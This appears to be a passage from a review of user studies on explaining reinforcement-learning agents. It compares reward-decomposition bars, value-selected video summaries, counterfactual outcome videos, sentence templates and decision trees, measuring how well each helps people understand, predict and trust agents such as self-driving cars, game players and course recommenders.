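Students who hadn't fully understood the explanations mostly asked either for the expected frequencies for other courses or for how the program had worked out its probabilities. Their request for a comparison was reasonable because the program describes its choice as "higher" than the rest only if the frequency is at least double the next highest. For frequencies of 0.86 and 0.50, it would use the phrase "as high as any other action", and the student wouldn't know that one was ahead. Khan and colleagues later added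 answers to questions about why one choice is better than another.

They also asked students whether they would rather have the program's explanation, the adviser's or both.

| Which is ... | Program only | Adviser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| Most trustworthy | 16% | 38% | 46% |
| Easiest to understand | 3% | 65% | 32% |

The high figures for "both" are unsurprising, since students gave up nothing by accepting a second explanation. Among those who chose just one, advisers led the program by 12 to 4 for being convincing and by 14 to 6 for trustworthiness, but neither lead is conclusive with so few people. Advisers led by 24 to 1 for ease of understanding. They could use the ordinary language of courses and careers, while the program filled in a template with variable names. The advisers and the program also explained different recommendations, which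 may account for some of the gap.

Khan and colleagues' method came sixth out of seven in the ranking of car explanations, yet most of these students thought it had helped them. The two results are compatible, because a student with no other explanation of a recommendation may welcome an awkward one and might still rank it near the bottom of a list of seven.

### Driving explanations from a program and from people

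*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that explains a self-driving car's actions in words alone. CEMA simulates 100 ways the traffic might have developed from the moment before an action, then separates the simulations in which the car takes that action from those in which it doesn't. It compares the two groups' averages for each part of the reward, including travel time, collisions and acceleration, and gives the part with the largest difference as the reason.

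This resembles a reward decomposition of the gap between two action values, put into words. In one scenario, a car changes lane because another vehicle has cut in front and is slowing down. CEMA's first explanation is that the lane change will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why it is faster, CEMA searches the simulations for actions by other vehicles that tend to accompany the lane change, and gives the explanation that the vehicle ahead will be slower.

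The researchers asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in four scenarios and had other participants judge the answers. Another 200 people then used a 5-point scale to rate ten explanations for each scenario, drawn at random from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 highest-rated human ones. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's on average. The published p-value for this difference is 0.21, although the estimate and its standard error imply about 0.05. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled as such, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, a significant difference.

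Either way, CEMA did about as well as people, which is impressive for a program that fills in simple sentences. The human standard was somewhat lower than "highest-rated" suggests. Some explanations reach the top 25 because the few people who first judged them happened to be generous, and new raters tend to score those lower. The writers were also members of the public with no inside knowledge of the car's plans.

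The evidence about trust is weaker. Half the participants answered questions about trust before they saw any explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 1.53 in the first group and 0.11 points higher in the second. But everyone saw explanations from both sources, and on average fewer than two in ten came from CEMA, so the increase can't be attributed to CEMA in particular. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have rated the explanations highly because they already trusted the cars. Several participants commented that they would prefer a more cautious car, and an explanation that a risky manoeuvre saves time would confirm their fears.

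This study shows that people accept explanations that describe expected outcomes in words. It had no numerical version for comparison, so it can't show that people prefer words to numbers.

### Explanations that name a goal

CEMA's first answer usually names something the car is trying to achieve. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examined whether people value this kind of explanation. They showed 54 people short animated clips of cars and asked them to respond in writing to four prompts. The first asked for a plain description, and the other three asked why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how its surroundings influenced it, and what changes would make it act differently. Another 382 people rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts, each person rating 13.

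Answers about goals and answers about influences both scored slightly higher than answers about hypothetical changes, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10. Asking writers for a purpose therefore produced no better explanations than asking for a cause. For a clip in which a car stops at a crossing, the best answer about goals was that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe, which averaged 4.80 out of 5. The best answer about influences cited the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn, and averaged 4.78.

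Goals had a clearer advantage when the researchers looked at what raters saw in each answer, regardless of the prompt it was written for. How far raters thought an explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions was the best predictor of its rated quality, and it predicted trust better than mentions of other vehicles, the road layout or traffic laws did. Writers also mentioned purposes without being asked, with 38 per cent of the plain descriptions containing a phrase such as "in order to" or "to let". Of the rated answers, 73 per cent mixed at least two kinds of explanation.

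The same person judged both an answer's mention of goals and its quality, so a general liking for the answer may account for part of the link between the two. Unlike the writers, the raters also didn't know where the car was going, so an answer that mentioned the destination told them something new, which may have been part of its appeal.

Gyevnar and colleagues described the car as self-driving to half the writers. This made no difference to the rated quality of the writers' answers or to how much the answers seemed to be about goals. However, the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the result concerns how people write about machines and doesn't show whether readers would want the same explanation for a human driver.

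These findings fit the high ranking of V-type explanations in the car experiment, since a sentence about where the car is heading easily sounds like a statement of purpose. They fit less well with the low ranking of R-type explanations, because designers use rewards to specify an agent's goals. The most likely reason for this mismatch is the wording of the explanations. "To let the pedestrians cross" and "because stopping for pedestrians earns a reward" may describe the same part of an MDP, but only the first sounds like something a driver would say.

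### Outcomes in words and in numbers

The studies agree that people without training in machine learning get little from a bare action value, but they disagree on whether people prefer words to numbers. Non-experts rated explanations built around a percentage 7.56 out of 10, and some of the students asked for more numbers than the course program gave them. In the car experiment, probabilities ranked low overall, though drivers were divided over them.

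People's ratings seem to depend more on what a number refers to than on whether an explanation contains one. In the car experiment, the probabilities were for particular events, while in Cruz and colleagues' trial they were for success in the whole task. A passenger can judge a 90 per cent chance of arriving without knowing anything else, but needs more information to judge a 90 per cent chance of a clear road.

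The drop in ratings for bare values also varied. In Cruz and colleagues' trial, the gap between the two kinds of explanation was 56 per cent of the scale for non-experts. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' experiment, experiential explanations and average values differed in understandability by about 27 per cent of the scale. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but Alabdulkarim and colleagues showed each person only one kind of explanation and told participants that higher values were better. Telling them how to read the numbers may have narrowed the gap.

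No study gave people the same expected outcome in both words and figures. For the invented lane change, one passenger could hear that the car "will very probably have a clear road ahead", a second that it "has a 90 per cent chance of a clear road ahead", a third that changing lane is "worth somewhat more than staying", and a fourth that changing lane is worth 6.65 and staying 5.40. If the first two passengers were happier than the last two, the named outcome would be responsible. If the first and third were happier than the second and fourth, people would prefer words. The existing studies mostly compare explanations like the second passenger's, or ones that name a danger, with explanations like the fourth's.

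## Tests of whether value displays help people understand an agent

A single action value doesn't show the reasons behind it, which may be why raw values helped people so little in the rating studies. To address this, researchers have tried splitting the value into parts and showing each part, or using the values to choose which scenes to show while keeping the numbers hidden. In most tests of these methods, participants had to describe an agent, predict its actions or identify its priorities, so the results are mainly evidence about understanding, though in one study participants also ranked the displays.

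### Splitting an action value into parts

Reward decomposition relies on the fact that rewards usually come in recognizable kinds. A designer lists the kinds, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. These add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Here c is a kind of reward, such as speed, and Q_c(s,a) is the discounted total of that kind of reward expected after action a. The sum is over all kinds of reward, and the agent still takes the action with the highest sum.

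In the invented lane-change example, suppose that the clear road and the drive behind the truck earn only rewards for speed, and that the −5 comes entirely from hard braking. The action values then split like this:

| Kind of reward | Change lane | Stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.10 | 5.40 | +2.70 |
| Hard braking | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Manoeuvre | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Total | 6.65 | 5.40 | +1.25 |

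A passenger who sees these figures as bars learns that the car accepts some discomfort to gain speed, which the totals don't show. But each bar combines how bad a result is with how likely it is, so the passenger can't tell whether the −0.45 means a one-in-ten chance of a result worth −5 or the certainty of a result worth −0.5.

The parts add up correctly only if they all assume the same future actions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, trained each part with this rule:

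Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [R_c(s,a) + γ Q_c(s′,a′)]

R_c is the immediate reward of kind c, α is the learning rate, and a′ is the next action of the agent as a whole. If each part instead used the next action that maximised its own value, the speed part would describe a car driven only for speed, and the braking part would describe one driven only to avoid hard braking. The bars could then add up to more than any real policy would earn.

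With many kinds of reward, a chart can have dozens of bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues, who proposed reward decomposition as a way to explain agents in 2019, also gave a rule for shortening the explanation:

1. For each kind of reward, subtract the alternative's value from the chosen action's value.
2. Add up the disadvantages, which are the negative differences.
3. Find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together.

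Suppose a car chooses a route that scores 30 better than the alternative on travel time, 10 worse on fuel and 4 better on comfort. The travel-time advantage alone outweighs the fuel disadvantage, so the explanation needs to mention only travel time. If the travel-time advantage were only 8, the route would still win by 2, but neither advantage would be enough alone, so the explanation would have to give both.

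This short list justifies the choice without fully describing it. A passenger who hears only about travel time doesn't learn that the route uses more fuel, unless the designer also lists disadvantages.

Reward decomposition fits the definition of a value-function-based explanation, because the length of each bar is part of an action value and so includes later rewards. The invented car, for example, gets no immediate reward for speed when it changes lane, yet speed has the longest bar. Nashed and colleagues class the method as reward-based, which is understandable because each bar is named after a reward.

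The overall conclusion depends on whether reward decomposition is classed as value-based or reward-based. If it is value-based, value displays have done well in several tests of understanding. If it is reward-based, those successes are evidence that information about rewards helps people understand agents, and there is little evidence that displays of values do. The classification doesn't affect the result of the car experiment, which ranked sentences about rewards but no charts.

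### Reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University and first reported the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Participants spent about two hours in a laboratory watching an agent play a strategy game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and has to attack an object in one of the four quarters. It gains points by damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

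At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps and one saw both. There were 24 bars, one for each of six kinds of reward for each of four actions. The researchers introduced them as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future".

A saliency map highlights the parts of a scene that most affect an agent's output. To make one for this game, the program altered one property of an object, such as turning a large fort into a small one, and measured how much part of the action value changed. Both displays in the strategy game therefore depended on action values, since the bars showed the values and the maps used changes in them to point out features of the present situation. Elizalde and colleagues' method in the car experiment picked present facts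 in much the same way as the maps did.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. They earned most of their marks for saying that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies in preference to allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. Full credit was 100 points, with small additions and deductions for other remarks. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.005). Judging from the published figures, the gap was about 23 points.

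Neither display alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both. Their other analysis makes this doubtful. Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). These comparisons use all 124 participants, so they can detect smaller effects than a comparison between two groups of about 30. They suggest that bars helped on average. Showing that people needed both displays would require testing whether bars helped more when maps were present, and the researchers report no such test.

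The marking scheme may have favoured participants who saw the bars. A quarter of the credit was for noticing that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the researchers had told these participants that the bars predicted its score. Of the 46 participants who mentioned this objective, 36 had seen bars. Some of the 36 may have learned it from the introduction and the labels, without learning much from the bars' lengths. Comparing them with a group that saw only the names of the six rewards would have shown how much the values added.

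The bars revealed a problem that was hard to find by watching the agent. Its values for harm to allies were strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random and hit its allies, and its values still reflected that risk although it no longer acted at random. Eight participants noticed that the values overstated the risk, and all eight had seen bars, but more than 50 others saw the same bars and didn't mention the problem. Someone checking an agent for faults would want to know about it, and a rule describing the agent's actions would probably leave it out, because the agent attacked allies only when it had no other option.

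The bars were less useful for predicting the next attack. They helped when an enemy tank was on the map, because the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. In one such case, only 19 participants predicted the attack correctly, and 13 of them had seen bars. But when the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. At three other decisions, people with no explanation did best and people with both displays did worst. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both displays tried to consider the tank's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy they were, and picked the wrong one.

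People who had seen bars also made their predictions differently. Those who saw only bars tried to imagine the next explanation at an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 for those who saw only maps. They cited the current state of the game at 9.1 decisions, compared with 11.6 for people who saw no explanation. Imagining the bars makes sense for someone who can estimate them well. For others, it draws attention away from the state of the game, where the relevant facts may be easy to see.

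Participants sometimes misread the charts. One thought the agent's goal was to construct reward bars by predicting the attributes of objects. Another thought the agent would nearly always pick the attack with the smallest penalty, but it picked the one with the highest total. That mistake is easy to make when a chart shows losses separately from gains, and a more prominent bar for the total might prevent it.

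People who saw bars also reported significantly more mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007). People with both displays ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One of them said it was "confusing all around" to work out the main reason for an action from the maps and bars. However, people with both displays could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with only maps had one. The extra maps could explain much of the overload, so the study doesn't show that adding bars to a simple display would have the same effect.

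Bars may be most useful to people who know little about the task. Among participants with no explanation, those with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games tended to describe the agent better (correlation 0.44). Among those with bars alone, experience was almost uncorrelated with how well they described it (−0.02). Beginners may have learned from the bars what experienced players could work out for themselves. This evidence is weak because the group with no explanation included only about five people without that experience.

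### Choosing scenes by the gap between action values

Nobody has to interpret 24 bars if the program keeps the values to itself. HIGHLIGHTS, a program by Amir and Amir (2018), uses action values to choose short clips of an agent's behaviour. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe how it works:

1. Run the agent many times and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
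2. Keep the most important states, up to a limit such as five.
3. Show each one in a clip that includes the moments before and after it.

The original measure of importance is the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max over actions a of Q(s,a) − min over actions a of Q(s,a)

The invented lane change has an importance of 1.25 when the car has only two actions. If the car could also drive off the road, an action worth −20, the importance would rise to 26.65. But the car could drive off an empty road just as easily, so this measure would make even an uneventful stretch seem important.

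Huber and colleagues had a related problem with Pacman, a game in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Their version has nine actions, some of which do the same thing. The agents had largely ignored certain actions, so the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. They therefore used the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. This brings the lane change back to 1.25, but it can miss danger. If two escape routes are equally good and every other action is fatal, the gap is zero.

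They also used a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which avoids showing nearly identical scenes. It can leave out an important moment that resembles one already in the summary and include a less important but different moment instead.

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and showed them clips of three Pacman agents. The first received the game's normal rewards, the second received rewards only for eating power pills, which let Pacman eat the ghosts for a short time, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Some participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Others saw random clips of recorded play, which mostly show common situations. Half of each group saw their clips overlaid with saliency maps, which were made by a different method from the one in the strategy game.

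Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. The table shows the average results.

| Measure | Saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Random clips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying important objects | No | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.008 |
| Score for identifying important objects | Yes | 2.55 | 0.73 | 0.00003 |
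| Better agent chosen, out of 3 | No | 2.10 | 1.63 | 0.014 |
| Better agent chosen, out of 3 | Yes | 2.13 | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| Satisfaction after identifying objects, 1 to 5 | No | 3.63 | 3.17 | 0.021 |
| Satisfaction after identifying objects, 1 to 5 | Yes | 3.52 | 3.12 | 0.035 |

The choice of clips clearly affected how well people understood the agents. When choosing between agents, people who saw random clips without saliency maps did little better than guessing, which would give an average of 1.5 correct choices out of 3. Saliency maps did not significantly improve performance in either task.

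The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.04 and 0.07 for satisfaction, so only the first would remain below 0.05. When the researchers asked about satisfaction again after the comparison of agents, they found no significant difference.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a short summary of the same study, Huber, Weitz and colleagues write that participants "preferred" the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. This claim is too strong for the study's design, because each participant saw only one kind of clip.

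Amir and Amir's earlier experiments are better evidence of preference. According to Huber and colleagues, 40 people in the first experiment and 48 in the second judged which of two Pacman agents was better. Each participant saw several kinds of summary. Participants did better with the HIGHLIGHTS summaries and said they preferred them to the alternatives.

Those alternatives were random clips and, in the first experiment, the first clips the agent produced. People therefore preferred clips chosen by value to clips that hadn't been chosen for being interesting. They might have liked clips just as much if a program had ignored values and picked moments when a ghost came close.

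### Reward bars and selected scenes together

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies that combined bars with HIGHLIGHTS. After exclusions, the study with a simulated motorway had 127 participants and the one with Pacman had 159. The researchers gave the agents different priorities. One car, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants decided which mattered more to the agent or whether it was indifferent.

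Half of the groups saw scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw randomly selected scenes. People without bars watched short videos. People with bars saw a still from the middle of each video, with the bars underneath. The researchers used stills because a chart takes time to read and its values change from moment to moment. As a result, people with bars had less information about what happened before and after each still than people who watched the videos.

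Bars improved people's judgements of the agents' priorities in both the motorway study (p-values between 0.014 and 0.018) and the Pacman study (p < 0.001). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS scenes were better than random ones in Pacman (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference on the motorway. With bars, HIGHLIGHTS brought no significant overall gain in either study.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helps when an agent's priorities are close together. They give two examples, shown here as the percentage of correct answers.

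| Comparison | Bars and HIGHLIGHTS | Bars and random scenes | HIGHLIGHTS only | Random scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up (8 points) or changing lanes (5 points) | 55% | 44% | 26% | 18% |
| Eating blue ghosts or normal pills | 31% | 20% | 30% | 12% |

The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and the differences between the first two columns are uncertain. There were three possible answers, so people who guessed would be right about a third of the time, and even the best group in the Pacman example did no better than that. The random videos seem to have led people towards the wrong answer.

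The task was also unusually well suited to bars. A participant asked whether a car gives more weight to speed or lane changes can compare the two bars and answer without knowing how the car behaves. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this match may explain why the choice of scenes mattered so little.

A further problem with the Pacman study is that the bars showed some of the evidence used to decide the correct answers. The researchers couldn't infer the agents' priorities directly from the rewards, because the maze contains far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts, and an agent can devote most of its effort to normal pills even though each one earns little. Instead, they decided the correct answers by watching several games and inspecting the agents' actions and action values, parts of which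 also appeared in the bars. This overlap probably made the advantage of bars look larger than it would with an independent test.

The bars are also ambiguous because there are so many normal pills. A long bar can mean that each reward is large or that the agent expects to collect many small ones. An owner who wanted to change the agent's behaviour would need to know which, because they might have to change the reward in the first case and the maze in the second.

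The better performance didn't come with higher ratings. On the motorway, satisfaction and confidence were similar in all four groups. In Pacman, the three groups with bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both gave average satisfaction ratings of 5.34 to 5.39 out of 7, against 4.93 for the group that saw random videos alone. The groups with bars judged the agents' priorities much better than the group with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone, but were no more satisfied.

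### Videos of the alternative action

Bars show how much reward an agent expects from an action, but viewers have to imagine the events that would produce that reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* tests COViz, a program that shows these events on a simulated motorway. It plays out the agent's chosen action and the action with the second-highest action value. After the first step, both versions of the car follow the agent's normal policy, and the video continues for seven steps. The real car is green, and a red outline shows where it would have gone had it taken the second action.

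The researchers first tried to choose scenes by the gap between action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. The videos were disappointing because a large gap at the moment of decision doesn't guarantee a difference that viewers can see. The alternative car usually returned to its original path straight away. In the invented lane change, for example, a car that had to stay behind the truck for one step might pull out at the next, and the two versions would soon be in the same place.

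They therefore compared the states at the end of the two paths:

I(s) = |V(s_k) − V(s′_k)|

Here s_k and s′_k are the states that the real and alternative cars reach after k steps. If the real car ended on a clear road, a state with value 10, and the alternative car ended behind a truck, a state with value 6, the scene would score 4. Values help to choose both the alternative action and the scenes, but the videos show no numbers. The videos resemble the V-type explanation in the car experiment, but they are visual and compare two futures.

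After exclusions, the first study had 115 participants and the second had 49. Each person in the first study saw one display, while everyone in the second saw outcome videos, reward bars and a combination of the two. The table shows the average share of correct answers to questions about which of two rewards mattered more to an agent.

| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video summary | 31% | – |
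| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination of videos and bars was significantly better than either display alone, while videos and bars did not differ significantly. Practice may have helped in the second study, where the combination always came last, but the result was almost the same in the first study.

Participants did not do very well with the separate displays. If they had only two possible answers, chance would be 50 per cent, and the scores for both displays would be below it. The researchers describe the results as better than random, which makes sense only if participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, as they could in Septon and colleagues' studies.

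Combining the bars with video helped most with an agent that received its largest reward for being in the right-hand lane. The car has to change lanes to get there, so a video alone can suggest that it values lane changes themselves. The bars distinguish between these two goals, and the video shows where the lane change takes the car.

However, some of the gain may have come from extra bars rather than from the videos. According to the researchers' description, the bars-only version covered the chosen action, while the combined version also had bars for the alternative. These extra bars let people see what the agent gave up, which could help even without a video. A fourth group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much each addition contributed.

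Participants in the second study also ranked the three displays. It is the only study in this group in which people chose between reward bars and something else. Of the 49 participants, 28 (57 per cent) ranked outcome videos first, and 26 (53 per cent) ranked the combination last, although people performed best with it. Random ranking would have put each figure at about 16. One participant found video "always easy for me to comprehend", another called the graph "more efficient", and a third found the combination "too confusing".

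This agrees with the car experiment, in which people liked sentences about future conditions. Most participants chose to watch where the car would go rather than see the rewards it expected, but they may have preferred videos to charts. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering a video of what the car did next with no alternative, or by describing both outcomes in a sentence. The fixed order may also have hurt the combined display, which was the most complicated and appeared when people were most tired.

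Satisfaction ratings showed little sign of these preferences. In the second study, they averaged 5.16 out of 7 for outcome videos, 5.06 for bars and 5.04 for the combination, and the differences were not significant. In the first study, people who saw only ordinary video summaries gave the highest average rating, 5.4, but got the fewest answers right. The differences in ratings were not significant in that study either.

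## Whether people prefer the explanations that help them most

Reward bars helped people judge an agent's priorities but did not make them more satisfied. Researchers have found similar gaps between what helps people and what they prefer when presenting a policy as sentences, diagrams or code.

### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people online a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree with three levels of checks, which the researchers presented in four ways:

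- a diagram of the tree
- basic text, which a program produced from the tree with a template
- modified text, with simpler wording and indented lines
- a short program made of "if" and "else" statements.

Every version contained the complete policy, so only the presentation differed. Each participant saw one version.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. It followed the same policy in both. They then watched four short clips, chose the car's next moves from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same four questions with the explanation in front of them and filled in a survey. The researchers scored the change in their predictions as follows:

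score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Each sum covers the four questions. Someone who began with a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 and ended with the right one with confidence 0.8 would gain 1.4 points on that question.

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions with the explanation | Tree above both texts |
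| Change in score | Tree and program above modified text |
| Perceived usefulness | Modified text above tree and program |
| Ease of use | Tree and both texts above program |
| Intention to use | Modified text above program |
| Trust | None |

The tree scored about 2.5 points higher than modified text on a scale from −8 to 8. In the published estimates, it also led to 1.26 more correct predictions than modified text and 1.14 more than basic text. The standard errors of these estimates, about 0.36, look too large for a count from 0 to 4 with nearly 60 people in each group. If the researchers counted each wrong answer as −1, as they did in the score, the real differences would be about 0.6 correct predictions.

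Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable but predicted the car's behavior better from the tree. The evidence about usability is weaker than the evidence about prediction. Only the modified text scored significantly higher than the tree, and only on perceived usefulness. Participants also rated "this explainable agent" as a whole, and they were never given a choice between text and a tree.

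The gap is clearer for the program. Participants rated it the hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless". But people who saw it gained about 1.4 points more than those who saw modified text.

Experience of computer science, which only 46 participants reported having, affected both the ratings and the predictions. As experience increased, people predicted worse with modified text relative to the tree and the program, and both texts had a smaller lead over the program in perceived usefulness. People with little experience therefore had more reason to favour text, because it put them at less of a disadvantage. Ratings averaged over everyone can mislead, but ratings can still help to show which format suits whom.

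Seeing the crash gave people a less favourable attitude to the car, but had no significant effect on their predictions or on how useful and easy to use they found it. It may have reduced trust, but those data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test. A crash is a sensible reason to dislike a car, but it doesn't affect whether a diagram is clear, so researchers who ask only how people feel about an explained agent may be measuring its driving rather than the explanation.

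### Eight ways to justify an answer

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more formats, but their agent suggested answers to 14 multiple-choice questions instead of making a series of decisions. The questions were about everyday situations, such as the best season for a hiker with allergies, and the agent got five wrong. The researchers wrote its explanations by hand. Each of the 286 participants saw one format, or no explanation, and then completed a 30-item survey, with a maximum score of 210, about how clear and usable the explanations were.

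| Format | What participants saw | Survey score | Trust | Nearest equivalent for a sequential agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer and what would make it right | 177 | 64.7 | What would change the action |
| Case-based | Three earlier questions with answers | 172 | 66.2 | Similar situations from training |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 | An F-type sentence |
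| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 | A saliency map |
| Crowd-sourced | The share of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 | None in these studies |
| Decision tree | Three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 | A policy tree |
| No explanation | The suggestion alone | 158 | 63.1 | The action alone |
| Probability scores | A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 | A probability for each action |

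Trees, counterfactuals and importance scores carry over to sequential agents fairly directly, but probability scores do so less well because they come from classifiers, where each answer is right or wrong on its own. Most of these formats would explain only one decision at a time.

Participants rated probability scores significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Counterfactuals were the only format they rated significantly above no explanation. But the formats did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers, the time taken or how often people accepted the agent's advice. With about 36 people per format, the study could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

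Survey scores for how much people liked an explanation had a correlation of 0.56 with their trust in the agent, but only 0.15 with how many questions they got right. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy between people, so the scores were a much better guide to trust than to accuracy.

The two formats with percentages show how much a small change can affect opinion. One group saw a table giving, for example, 85, 10, 5 and 0 per cent for the four answers. Another read that "85% of experts agreed on this answer" and scored the explanations 21 points higher on average. Silva and colleagues describe the information as the same, but a vote by experts gives people a reason to believe the answer, while a program's own probability doesn't. The wording and the imaginary experts may both have raised the scores.

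### People who depart from the majority

Some people may also want something different from what people prefer on average. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, asked 17 people to direct a self-driving car through a simulated city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. About 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned that an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day, signalled a mistake.

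On average, participants ranked sentences first, saliency maps second and trees third, but 20 per cent preferred trees to saliency maps. Five of the 17 accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with a format other than sentences, and eight did at least as well with another format as with sentences. Several people did worst with the format they liked best.

The group as a whole therefore preferred sentences, but some of its members did not. With only 17 people in one session, it is hard to tell how poorly the group's preference predicts an individual's. Each person saw only a few wrong suggestions in each format, so one lapse of attention could change which format appeared to suit them. Participants also didn't rank the formats again on another day, which would have separated lasting preferences from passing ones.

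*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, with 30 participants. Participants again preferred sentences, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with saliency maps. With trees, they took longer to decide but were less likely to make two mistakes in a row. People who favoured a particular format didn't do better with it, though few can have favoured anything but sentences.

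Here, unlike in the highway study, the most popular format was also a good one, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the highway study, people had to apply a whole policy to a new situation, and a tree lets them follow one branch and ignore the rest. In the city study, they had to notice an irrelevant reason, which is easy to spot in a sentence such as "We should turn left because it's near noon."

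In a second experiment, with 60 people, Silva and colleagues tested what happens when a program chooses formats according to each person's preferences. The program kept two sets of probabilities for choosing among the formats. One, d_P, depended on whether the person had asked to see more of each format, and the other, d_T, on how often they had made mistakes with it. A balanced version of the program combined them:

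d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

A neural network predicted which way the person would turn, and λ was the probability it assigned to the correct turn. If that probability was 0.8, the person's preferences counted most. If the network instead assigned 0.8 to a wrong turn, λ was 0.2. Suppose that d_P gave trees a probability of 0.1 and d_T gave them 0.5. The person would see a tree 18 per cent of the time when λ was 0.8 and 42 per cent of the time when it was 0.2.

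People gave more positive feedback at the junctions when the program followed only their preferences, but they also accepted more wrong suggestions than with the balanced version (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04). Each participant compared the balanced version with one of four others, so if the groups were equal, only about 15 people made this comparison. With so few people and several tests, the result needs to be replicated.

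Afterwards, however, participants didn't rate the balanced version significantly better or worse at meeting their preferences than a version that considered only their mistakes. Some kept seeing trees after asking not to, but didn't object as long as they were getting to their destination. The preferences people express at a junction may therefore differ from those they have at the end of the journey.

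### The argument for objective measures

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers rely too heavily on what people say about explanations. Ratings can change with the wording of a question or the mix of participants, and researchers often treat a good rating as proof that an explanation works without testing it on its intended task. Gyevnar and Towers would judge explanations by their "actionability", or ability to affect what people do.

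For people checking an agent for faults, Gyevnar and Towers suggest testing whether they can predict its next action, identify its overall goal and its next subgoal, and find a change to the situation that would make it act differently. For people working alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's results and how often its members get in each other's way. Researchers can also record how long people take. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, which the highway study lacked. Some of the improvement in that study may have come from seeing the same clips twice, although this would apply to all four formats.

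Objective tests also limit which explanations researchers can compare. An explanation that names the next action would reveal the answer to the first test, and a V-type sentence saying where the car is heading could reveal its next subgoal. Researchers would have to leave out such explanations or choose a test that makes them look less useful than they are.

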